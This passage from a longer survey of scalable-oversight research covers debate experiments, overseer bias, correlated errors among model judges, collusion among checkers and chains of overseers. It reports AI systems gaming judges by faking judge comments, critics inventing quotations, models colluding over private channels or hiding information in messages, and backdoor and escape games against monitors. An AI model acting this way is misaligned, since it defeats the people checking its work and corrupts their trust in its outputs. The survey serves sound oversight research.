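| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Maths | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points (hundredths of macro-F1) on the puzzles and, for the larger Qwen pair, on code. The Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. The other two pairs gained almost nothing on code.

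Where debate helped, it did so mostly by making judges approve fewer wrong solutions. In those first three cases, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected hardly any more correct ones. This is the more useful kind of improvement if the verdicts serve as rewards in training, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them.

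Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the same three cases, judges who saw one critique and judges who saw the full debate gave the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time. Debate theory relies on a long exchange to narrow the dispute to something the judge can check, but a single input on which a program fails is enough to show that the program is wrong. A developer who wants a verdict on a program could therefore use one critique and skip the rest of the debate. Elasky and colleagues limit this advice to judging finished answers, since further rounds may still matter in training.

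Debate's advantage in maths shrinks or disappears when it is compared with showing the judge only the solution, rather than with consultancy. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after a debate, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The consultant had persuaded the judge to approve wrong answers, and the critic only reversed that effect. For the larger Qwen pair, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points but beat showing the judge only the solution by about 5.

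### Is the gain an artefact of the measure?

A commenter called Julian objected that macro-F1 favours judges who approve and reject about equally often. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who approves 50 percent of them at random scores 0.50, while one who approves 90 percent at random scores about 0.40. Since consultancy makes judges approve more, debate could get a better score without making them any better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

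The researchers responded by calculating what random judges with the same approval rates would score. For the larger Qwen pair on code, such judges would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, so this effect explains about one of the 14 points. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is the share of correct solutions accepted plus the share of wrong ones rejected, minus 1. Any random judge scores zero on average, however often it approves. Debate still scored higher in all five cases where they had reported a gain.

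Debate's gains are real, but some are small when measured by accuracy. Debate raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the puzzles and by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on code. In maths, the same pair gained 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 2.5 points in accuracy, or about 18 more correct verdicts out of 738.

Julian's other complaint was that this was hardly debate. The critic is free to agree with the proposer, so he called the set-up a "scaffolded grader". The researchers accept that it isn't adversarial. It is a fair test of whether a judge can use honest criticism, but debate was meant for situations where a model is trying to mislead the judge, and no model in this set-up does that.

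### Checking the critic or copying it

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says.

Neither condition held for the two pairs that failed on code. Their critics were at most about a point better than their judges, and their judges checked less when they had a critic. The gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16 to 31 percent with one. For the three successful pairs, the figure was 78 to 100 percent in every format. Because both conditions failed together, and in only two pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more.

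The June post describes this as a minimum level of ability that varies by subject. Judges below it summarize the arguments, and when they do try to check something, they make basic arithmetic mistakes.

Judges above the floor may not be doing much checking either, since their scores came within three points of the critic's own. The post reports that the larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it gets right, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from question difficulty, because critics get the harder questions wrong. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is mostly rubber-stamping, even though they told it to solve the problem itself.

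If they are right, the protocol works because the critic is good and honest, and a dishonest critic could do a lot of harm. A judge who copies the critic still accepts an AI system's answer on trust, though from a different system.

### Letting the experts settle it

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make the judge's job easier. They collected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In ordinary debate, each model had to stick to its answer. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the specific point that divided them, and either could switch to the other's answer. A small model then gave the verdict.

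| How the judge decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After reading two separate arguments | 57.0% |
| After disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

The score for debate is remarkably bad. Tossing a coin between the two models' answers would have got 50 percent right.

But the judge contributed very little to the 62.1 percent. The two models nearly always ended up agreeing, and when they did, a GPT-4o mini judge adopted their answer 605 times out of 607. Always using the better model's answer in each pair, without discussion or a judge, would have scored 64.6 percent. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution, presumably because those judges could follow the arguments.

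The method is a reasonable way to get a single answer from two honest experts, but it offers no protection against dishonest ones, who could agree on any answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason in good faith, and they also warn of "agreement traps", in which the model that had the right answer gives it up.

### When a little fact-checking hurts

Judges could also check some of the facts for themselves. In an experiment from April 2026, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about three invented continents, and one copy had to defend a wrong answer. Both had a page-long description of the continent. The judge didn't, but it could put a few yes-or-no questions to another copy that did.

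A judge running on the same 70B model picked the dishonest side in 1.9 percent of 318 debates when there were no questions. The rate rose to 8.8 percent with one question and 9.4 percent with two, then fell to 5.3 percent with five. A much smaller judge, Llama 3 8B, picked the dishonest side 18.6 percent of the time with no questions and 26.1 percent with two.

One reason was that the fact-checker made mistakes. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, so the correct reply was that the text didn't address this. The fact-checker answered "no", which made the honest side appear to be lying. The smaller judge more often asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest side, got a "yes", and concluded that the whole argument was sound.

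With 20 questions, the larger judge got all 39 debates right, so checking is not inherently harmful. The problem is treating one answer as settling the debate. The conference organizer who spot-checked a schedule avoided part of this problem by picking requirements at random. Here the judge picked from statements the debaters had chosen to make, and a dishonest debater can make many true statements.

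### People as judges

Michael and colleagues tested judges who began with no strong opinion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a related point in three short turns each.

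In the debate group, the share of people with the right answer rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among people who heard from a single consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Debate corrected some false beliefs, and people who were very sure of themselves afterwards were right about three times in four. But the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. After the debate, people were only about 8 points better than a coin toss between the two statements.

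AI judges were much less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which may be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Given Elasky and colleagues' floor of ability, one would expect some judges to do worse after hearing both sides.

An earlier experiment from the same group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), bears on debate's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which supports the claim. But arguing against their beliefs could lead them to produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments, which is a little worrying if a judge is easily impressed.

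### How AI help biases its overseers

In practice, an overseer will often know the AI system's answer before starting to check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how this affects people. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave their own estimate, saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time but not always, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online.

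GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time. After their research, participants were right 74 percent of the time, so they would have done as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer. The half who also received research guidance written by GPT-4 to help them check its answers scored 73 percent. Experts later judged that only 39 percent of the suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

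Worse, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many of them reasoned that they had found nothing to contradict it. One participant wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". This reasoning is partly sound, since the system was usually right and a failed search for errors is some evidence that there are none. But that evidence is very weak if people can't recognize an error when they see one, and they gave it too much weight.

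Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people and an unreliable assistant did better together than either did alone. On the exam questions, people who got the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the assistant (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and those who asked it nothing did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the assistant when they didn't. That would produce a good score without anyone catching the assistant's mistakes, and it would stop being oversight once people knew none of the answers.

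The message counts don't prove this, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. The explanation also doesn't fit the questions about a long story, where participants had no prior knowledge. Even so, the exam results are weaker evidence for oversight than they first appeared.

The freelancers worked with a fairly old model and had no opponent to point out its errors, so their results aren't evidence against debate, but they do suggest a tougher test for it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight protocol had outperformed open consultancy with a frontier model.

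### Debaters that learn to win

Most of these debaters had never practised against their judge. In training, a model would face the same judge many thousands of times and could learn its weaknesses.

The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated this by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and selecting the ones a weaker judge rated highest. On the programming problems, stricter selection produced solutions the judge approved more often but that were less often correct. Adding a critic fixed this. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference, though with so few problems the group could easily have missed a modest effect.

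In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The model earned a reward whenever a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its final answer correct. Neither model saw the answer key.

Without a critic, the solver learned to cheat, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It claimed that problems were flawed, used authoritative language and added comments to its solutions that were written as if by the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained these fake comments.

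In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge believed the solver less. The impersonation did not become established, and the judge stayed about as accurate as before. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the experimenters trained it on the answer key. With a critic, the accuracy also stayed at its peak. This stability matters more than the small gain of about two points, because developers without an answer key could not tell when to stop training.

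This is the best evidence so far that debate can work as Irving and colleagues intended. In early runs, though, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, until the experimenters limited it to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues now think that fooling the judge is the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They cite similar work by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

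The training also didn't make the critic honest. It was told to confirm correct solutions, which it did often at first but hardly ever by the end, and it began quibbling over the wording of the problems. When the experimenters took away the judge's ability to reason at length, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate again, so a single critique may not be enough once the critic has learned to mislead the judge.

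In another test, the experimenters told the solver to give wrong answers. It obeyed at first, and once revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon taught it to ignore the instruction, since solving the problem was the easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might hide the deception better and be harder to change.

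The gap between solver and judge was also modest. The solver solved 74.7 percent of the problems, and the judge could solve 66.7 percent by itself. Debate worked well across one much larger gap that Elasky and colleagues tested, on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 percent and its judge only 12.5 percent. But anyone can test a proposed rule on a puzzle's example grids, so the judge was probably much better at checking solutions than at finding them. People supervising a system that designs drugs or plans an economy may not have that advantage, and they won't have an answer key either. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that even for code, tests can't measure everything people want, such as whether others will be able to maintain the code.

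In another experiment with the answer key, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. A separate run had confirmed that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But it learned only slowly to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too erratic to provide much of a training signal.

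## Asking several models: how far their errors are independent

A simpler kind of cross-checking than debate is to show the same work to several models separately and accept it only if none objects. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the models miss the same errors.

### Three checkers with a shared blind spot

Suppose a company has 10,000 faulty pieces of code and three checkers that each miss 10 percent of them. If the misses are independent, the first checker misses 1,000 pieces, the second misses 100 of those, and the third misses 10 of those. So 0.1 percent of the faulty pieces get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

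Now suppose that 500 of the faults (5 percent) are of a kind that no checker recognises. Each checker still misses 1,000 faults in total, but 500 of them are always the same ones. The other 500 come from the remaining 9,500 faults, so the checker misses about 5.3 percent of those. Three checkers then let through

500 + 9,500 × 0.053³ ≈ 501

faults, which is 5 percent of the total.

| Checkers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with the blind spot |
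|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 526 |
| 3 | 10 | 501 |
| 10 | Almost certainly none | 500 |

With the blind spot, the second checker is well worth having, the third catches another 25 faults, and the tenth catches almost nothing. If the company tested each checker on its own, it would find a miss rate of 10 percent with or without the blind spot, so it couldn't tell from those tests whether the blind spot existed.

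### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago with N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, in the hope that different people will make different mistakes. The versions run together, and the system uses the output that most of them produce.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and could consult textbooks but not each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

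Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in understanding. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these values. The shared mistakes turned up at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

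Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They blamed its results on a casual development process and "classroom programmers", and said that their own studies had found no such problem. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA studies had never tested for independence, and that the UCLA programs with published failure rates had failed far more often than theirs. They also cited a NASA study of 20 new programs, which had reached the same conclusion and whose team included one of the critics.

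Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, but they never claimed that N-version programming was useless. According to their reply, an average version failed about 700 times in a million, and an average system of three versions about 40 times. The failure counts of the individual versions imply that independent failures would have brought this down to about once. Voting therefore cut failures by a factor of about 17, compared with the factor of more than 600 expected if failures were independent.

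Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that errors are independent in very reliable systems. If three independent versions of a program would fail together only once in a billion runs, no practical test is long enough to tell whether the actual rate is that low. The same is true of AI errors that are catastrophic but very rare.

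### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents running on 23 models and had each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million further inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

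The most common cause was a mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, although a circle of radius 5 contains them all. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by agents from different companies.

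Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This slightly overstates the benefit of voting, because one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average before voting would have been about 173. About 68 percent of the possible trios never failed. The others failed about 416 times each on average, roughly as often as a typical faulty program did by itself. Voting nearly always removed the shared mistake completely if one member of the trio had made it, and left it as it was if two had.

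### How alike language models' mistakes are

Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured how far models agree beyond chance. On a multiple-choice question, a model gives each option a probability. The observed agreement, o, is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement, e, is what this would be for two unrelated models of the same accuracy whose errors fall evenly on the wrong options. The similarity is then

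(o − e)/(1 − e)

which is zero for unrelated models and at most 1.

Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 80 percent, on questions with five options. Then e is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/4 = 0.65. If they actually agree 72 percent of the time, their similarity is 0.07/0.35 = 0.2.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend using a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60 percent, compared with the one third expected if models chose wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models had highly correlated errors even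 when their developers and designs were different.

Models that act as judges tend to favor models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. The largest Qwen2.5 model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent against 41 percent). On average, a judge's marks had a correlation of 0.84 with its similarity to the model it was marking. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since good models resemble good judges, but a link remained for every judge after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

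Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. The underrating is more worrying for scalable oversight, where the judge is by definition weaker than the model it judges. If the judge compares each answer with its own, it will mark the stronger model down for correct answers to questions the judge got wrong.

### Hard questions or shared blind spots

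Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that some of this similarity may just reflect the difficulty of the questions. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, which two models always get right, and 50 hard ones, which each gets right half the time, independently of the other. Both models will be wrong on about 12 of the 100 questions, compared with the 6 or so expected from their overall accuracy of 75 percent, although they share no particular weakness.

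When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, much of the excess similarity disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, so the adjustment also removes the similarity caused by the blind spot. Jo and colleagues accept that they can't tell from their data whether difficulty or shared blind spots explain the similarity.

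*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. But even ideal forecasters would look highly correlated by this measure, because if they all sensibly give an event a 70 percent chance and it doesn't happen, they are all wrong by the same amount.

An error that all the checkers miss gets through whether they share a blind spot or the error is simply hard to see. Knight and Leveson observed about their programs that, in operation, it matters only that they fail on the same input. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. A model from another company may well lack a particular blind spot, but it is unlikely to help with a question that is hard for every model.

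### What a panel of judges is worth

A formula from survey statistics converts a panel of correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. However many judges of this kind somebody added, the figure could never exceed 1/0.391, which is about 2.6.

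The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. On a second set of sentences, the best member was right 84.2 percent of the time, compared with 77.7 percent for the panel. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong about one time in eleven. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, though, because the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items that divided them.

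Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two answers was better. The models' accuracy was about 92 percent, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Controlling for question difficulty, as measured by weaker models, hardly changed the correlation. This suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain the shared errors, although questions that are hard for weak models may not be hard for strong ones.

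Strong and weak judges had far fewer errors in common. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to a panel of six strong ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But because the weaker judges were often wrong, the accuracy of the panel's majority vote rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok did better by themselves, at 93.3 percent.

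Asking one model several times is even less useful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a jury of five copies of a small Qwen model was 48.2 percent accurate, compared with 46.3 percent for a single copy.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either, since Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) suggests choosing models by using a compression program to test how many patterns their writing shares. If compressing two models' texts together saves a lot of space, the models probably produce text in similar ways. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs that shared fewer patterns also tended to share fewer wrong answers.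 The relationship was fairly weak, but it went in the same direction on all ten benchmarks, and the method doesn't require access to the models' internals.

### Disagreement as a warning

Taking a vote among models discards some of the correct answers they give. On a test of Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026). At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but with four options per question, 15 random guesses would include the right answer about as often. Having a correct answer among the 15 is useful only to a judge who can recognise it.

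Disagreement between models can still show people where to look for errors. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have one model answer a question and a second model read the answer and calculate the probability of each word, without writing anything itself. A low probability suggests an error. For example, if the first model confidently states that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a second model that assigns most of the probability to 1941 will give 1942 a low probability.

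The method uses one model to check another's answers. Its score is how often it rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so random guessing would score 0.5. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the method scored 0.73 on average, compared with about 0.6 for the answering model's own uncertainty. Checkers much more capable than the answering model did no better on MMLU than those only slightly more capable, and some of the best results came from pairing models of the same size from different families. On TriviaQA, where models answer factual questions in their own words, more capable checkers did clearly better, presumably because a checker has to know the fact to notice that an answer is wrong.

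The MMLU result does not show that equally capable models can check each other. In the best same-size pair, the checker answered 72 percent of the questions correctly, while the model it was checking answered only 56 percent correctly. In one TriviaQA pair with almost equal scores, the signal was worse than chance. All the models were small, and Gorbett and Jana never tested a checker weaker than the model it was checking, which is the case that matters most for oversight.

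No method of this kind can detect an error that all the models share, because the models then agree. In the company with the blind spot, disagreement would lead people to nearly all of the other 9,500 faults but to none of the 500 that the models all miss.

### When checkers stay silent on purpose

A checker may let a fault through because it shares the mistake and doesn't detect it, or because it is colluding and doesn't report what it detects. These problems need different remedies. Rewarding checkers for each fault they report may break up collusion, but it won't help them detect mistakes they share. A more capable checker may detect more faults, but it may also be better at colluding.

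Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long argued for dividing AI work among many specialised systems, thinks collusion "can readily be avoided". In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A scheme that works even if some refuse to join | A scheme that fails unless all join |
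| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposing goals |
| Free communication | Restricted communication |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | No such shared knowledge |

He argues that developers have good practical reasons to choose the right-hand column anyway. They would want several systems to propose plans, several others to criticise those plans, and only as much communication as the work requires.

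How much additional systems help depends on how independent they are. Suppose any one of ten critics could expose a bad plan, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of doing so. The chance that none does is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent. With 20 critics, it falls to about 1 percent. But if the critics are copies of one model and all make the same choice, the chance stays at 80 percent however many there are. Drexler calls for diverse systems, but the evidence on correlated errors suggests that models from different companies are less diverse than one might expect. However, that evidence is about mistakes, and models that make similar mistakes don't necessarily have similar goals.

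Whether one honest critic is enough depends on the rule for acting on its report. A majority vote is a bad rule because six colluding critics out of ten can outvote the other four. Letting any single critic trigger an investigation is safer, although extra critics, like extra human checks, also mean more false alarms. The investigators then need to be able to tell who is right. If the honest critic's objection is too difficult for them to assess, the other critics can deny it.

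The remaining conditions are easy to meet when systems answer one question at a time on a closed machine, but much harder when agents work together for days, share files and can read each other's earlier work. *Colosseum* (2026) reports that many models, when given a private channel, used it to gain an advantage for themselves and a partner without being told to collude. Restricting the channels may not be enough, since a system can also hide information in small choices within legitimate messages, as the theoretical work on debate showed. Copies of the same model may not need to communicate at all if each can predict what the others will do.

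Drexler's conditions are sensible design rules, but "readily" is too optimistic. Benchmark scores can't show whether he is right, because a model has little to gain from protecting another model's wrong answer in an exam. A better test would be to plant a fault that a checker reliably reports when the code is presented as a person's work, then present the same code as another model's. If the checker no longer reports the fault, a shared blind spot can't be the reason. But a capable system might recognise the test and report the fault only because people were watching.

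## Using each generation of AI to check the next

A panel of checkers is of little use if the model under review is far more capable than any of them. One way to avoid this is to keep each capability gap small. People check a model slightly more capable than they are, that model helps them check a slightly stronger one, and so on. If every step works, people can supervise a system they could not have judged directly.

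Paul Christiano was working on this idea in 2016 as a PhD student at Berkeley. *Supervising AI Growth* (Davey, 2016) explains it with three systems. System 1 helps trainers evaluate the more capable System 2, which they then use to train System 3. Christiano pointed out that people might need several hours to evaluate a decision that a machine made in one second. System 1 can help because it processes a lot of information quickly, even though it is less capable than System 2.

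He also warned that the human part shrinks with every step, until "it's effectively just one machine evaluating another machine's behavior", and that the machines may drift from what people want. Davey compares such a system to a large organisation whose work is too complex for any individual to understand, and which may come to pursue goals people wouldn't like.

### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

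Two papers from 2018 turned the idea into training methods. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, described amplification. Suppose someone has to judge whether a dam's 600-page safety report is sound, but the current model is reliable for only 50 pages. The person gives 50 pages each to 12 copies of the model and combines their answers. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process with 12 copies of the new model, which can handle 7,200 pages between them. After three rounds, one answer stands in for 12³ = 1,728 answers from the original model, provided that no accuracy is lost in any round.

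The method works only for questions that people can break into parts. A crack on page 40 may matter only because of a rainfall figure on page 510, and if the two copies don't mention these details, the person won't connect them. The 2018 experiments used algorithmic puzzles, and software took the person's place, so they didn't test how well people can divide up a real question.

Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A reward model learns from people's ratings to predict how highly they would rate a piece of work, and its predictions are used as rewards to train an AI agent. When the work is too difficult for people to rate unaided, agents already trained this way on easier tasks help them. Somebody rating a computer chip design, for example, might have one agent estimate how hot the chip will run and another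 look for security holes. The rating is then only as reliable as those agents, whose reliability depends on the ratings used to train them.

### Rating overseers like chess players

Neither paper calculated how likely a chain is to work, but Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to do so in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They note that US regulators want a nuclear reactor's risk of core damage to be below one in 10,000 per year, and that AI oversight has no comparable figure.

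They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which does the checking, and a usually more capable Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model gets an Elo rating in each role, as chess players do. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard should win with probability

1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings mean an even chance. A Guard that is 400 points behind should win one game in 11.

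Each model also has a general ability rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. A 400-point gap means people prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times out of 11. Engels and colleagues wanted to know how much an extra point of general ability adds to a model's skill as a Guard or Houdini.

The researchers expected that as models become more capable, their skill at a game would stay flat until they can play at all, then rise, then level off once there is nothing left to learn. To test this, they had models write programs for a game in which two players take turns to count on by one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 16 can always win, because the opponent must stop between 17 and 20, and the player can then reach 21. In the same way, a player who says 1, 6 or 11 can always reach the next number in the series. A program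 that follows this strategy plays perfectly, so a more capable model can't write a better one. The results roughly followed the expected shape.

They then used four games that are more like oversight. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that a chain of Guards succeeds when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gains more skill from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
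|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must work out which player is secretly killing them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right side after hearing two debaters | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot a hidden flaw in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate's score of 51.7 percent is hardly better than having no oversight, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In the other three games, a player who acts at random almost never wins, so Debate's higher score doesn't show that it works best.

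In Backdoor Code, the Houdini's altered program had to pass its original tests, give a wrong output on an input the Houdini chose, and get past the Guard. More capable Houdinis did better because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were better hidden. Even the strongest Houdinis succeeded not much more than 50 percent of the time against the weakest Guards, so the 10 percent in the table presumably comes from extending the fitted lines to models stronger than any in the experiment.

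Wargames is the least convincing of the four. The two sides each submitted five actions per simulated month, and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the results and decided after five months whether the AI had escaped. In 12 percent of the games, Gemini made up the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, as the target of the AI's manipulation. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that simulating an escape is very different from escaping.

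The percentages are therefore poor forecasts. The models were also following instructions to misbehave, and much stronger ones have come out since. The more useful result is that overseers and the models they check improve at different rates, which depend on the task. A company could measure both rates for its own checks to find out which side is improving faster.

### How many links a chain should have

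Adding links to the chain narrows the gap at each link but creates more places where oversight can fail. Engels and colleagues calculate the number of links that best balances these effects. Suppose that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, so it wins ten times out of 11. Suppose also that general ability adds equally to both sides' skill, and that the final model is 800 points above the first Guard.

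| Links | Ability gap at each link | Chance that one link holds | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 80 | 86% | 23% |
| 20 | 40 | 89% | 9% |

A chain of four links works best, but it still fails two times out of three. Twenty links work no better than one because each link adds a chance of failure, and a Guard fails once in 11 games even when there is no capability gap.

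Making the check easier for the Guard helps much more. With an 800-point advantage instead of 400, the best chain has five links and succeeds 88 percent of the time. In games that favour the Guard very strongly, the best number of links is one for every 174 points of the total gap.

If the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, a single link is best, because each extra link adds a game that the Guard will probably lose. A chain can therefore help over larger gaps only if the check already works well at equal ability. In Backdoor Code, where the Houdini gains more from general ability, two links were best over a middle range of gaps, and the best number fell back to one at larger gaps.

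### Links that depend on each other

Long chains need extremely reliable links. If each of twenty links independently has a 99 percent chance of holding, the whole chain has an 82 percent chance. At 95 percent per link, the chance falls to 36 percent. For the whole chain to have a 95 percent chance of holding, each link would need a 99.74 percent chance. Confirming that a method is this reliable would take almost 1,200 trials without a failure, and there won't be 1,200 generations of models to test it on.

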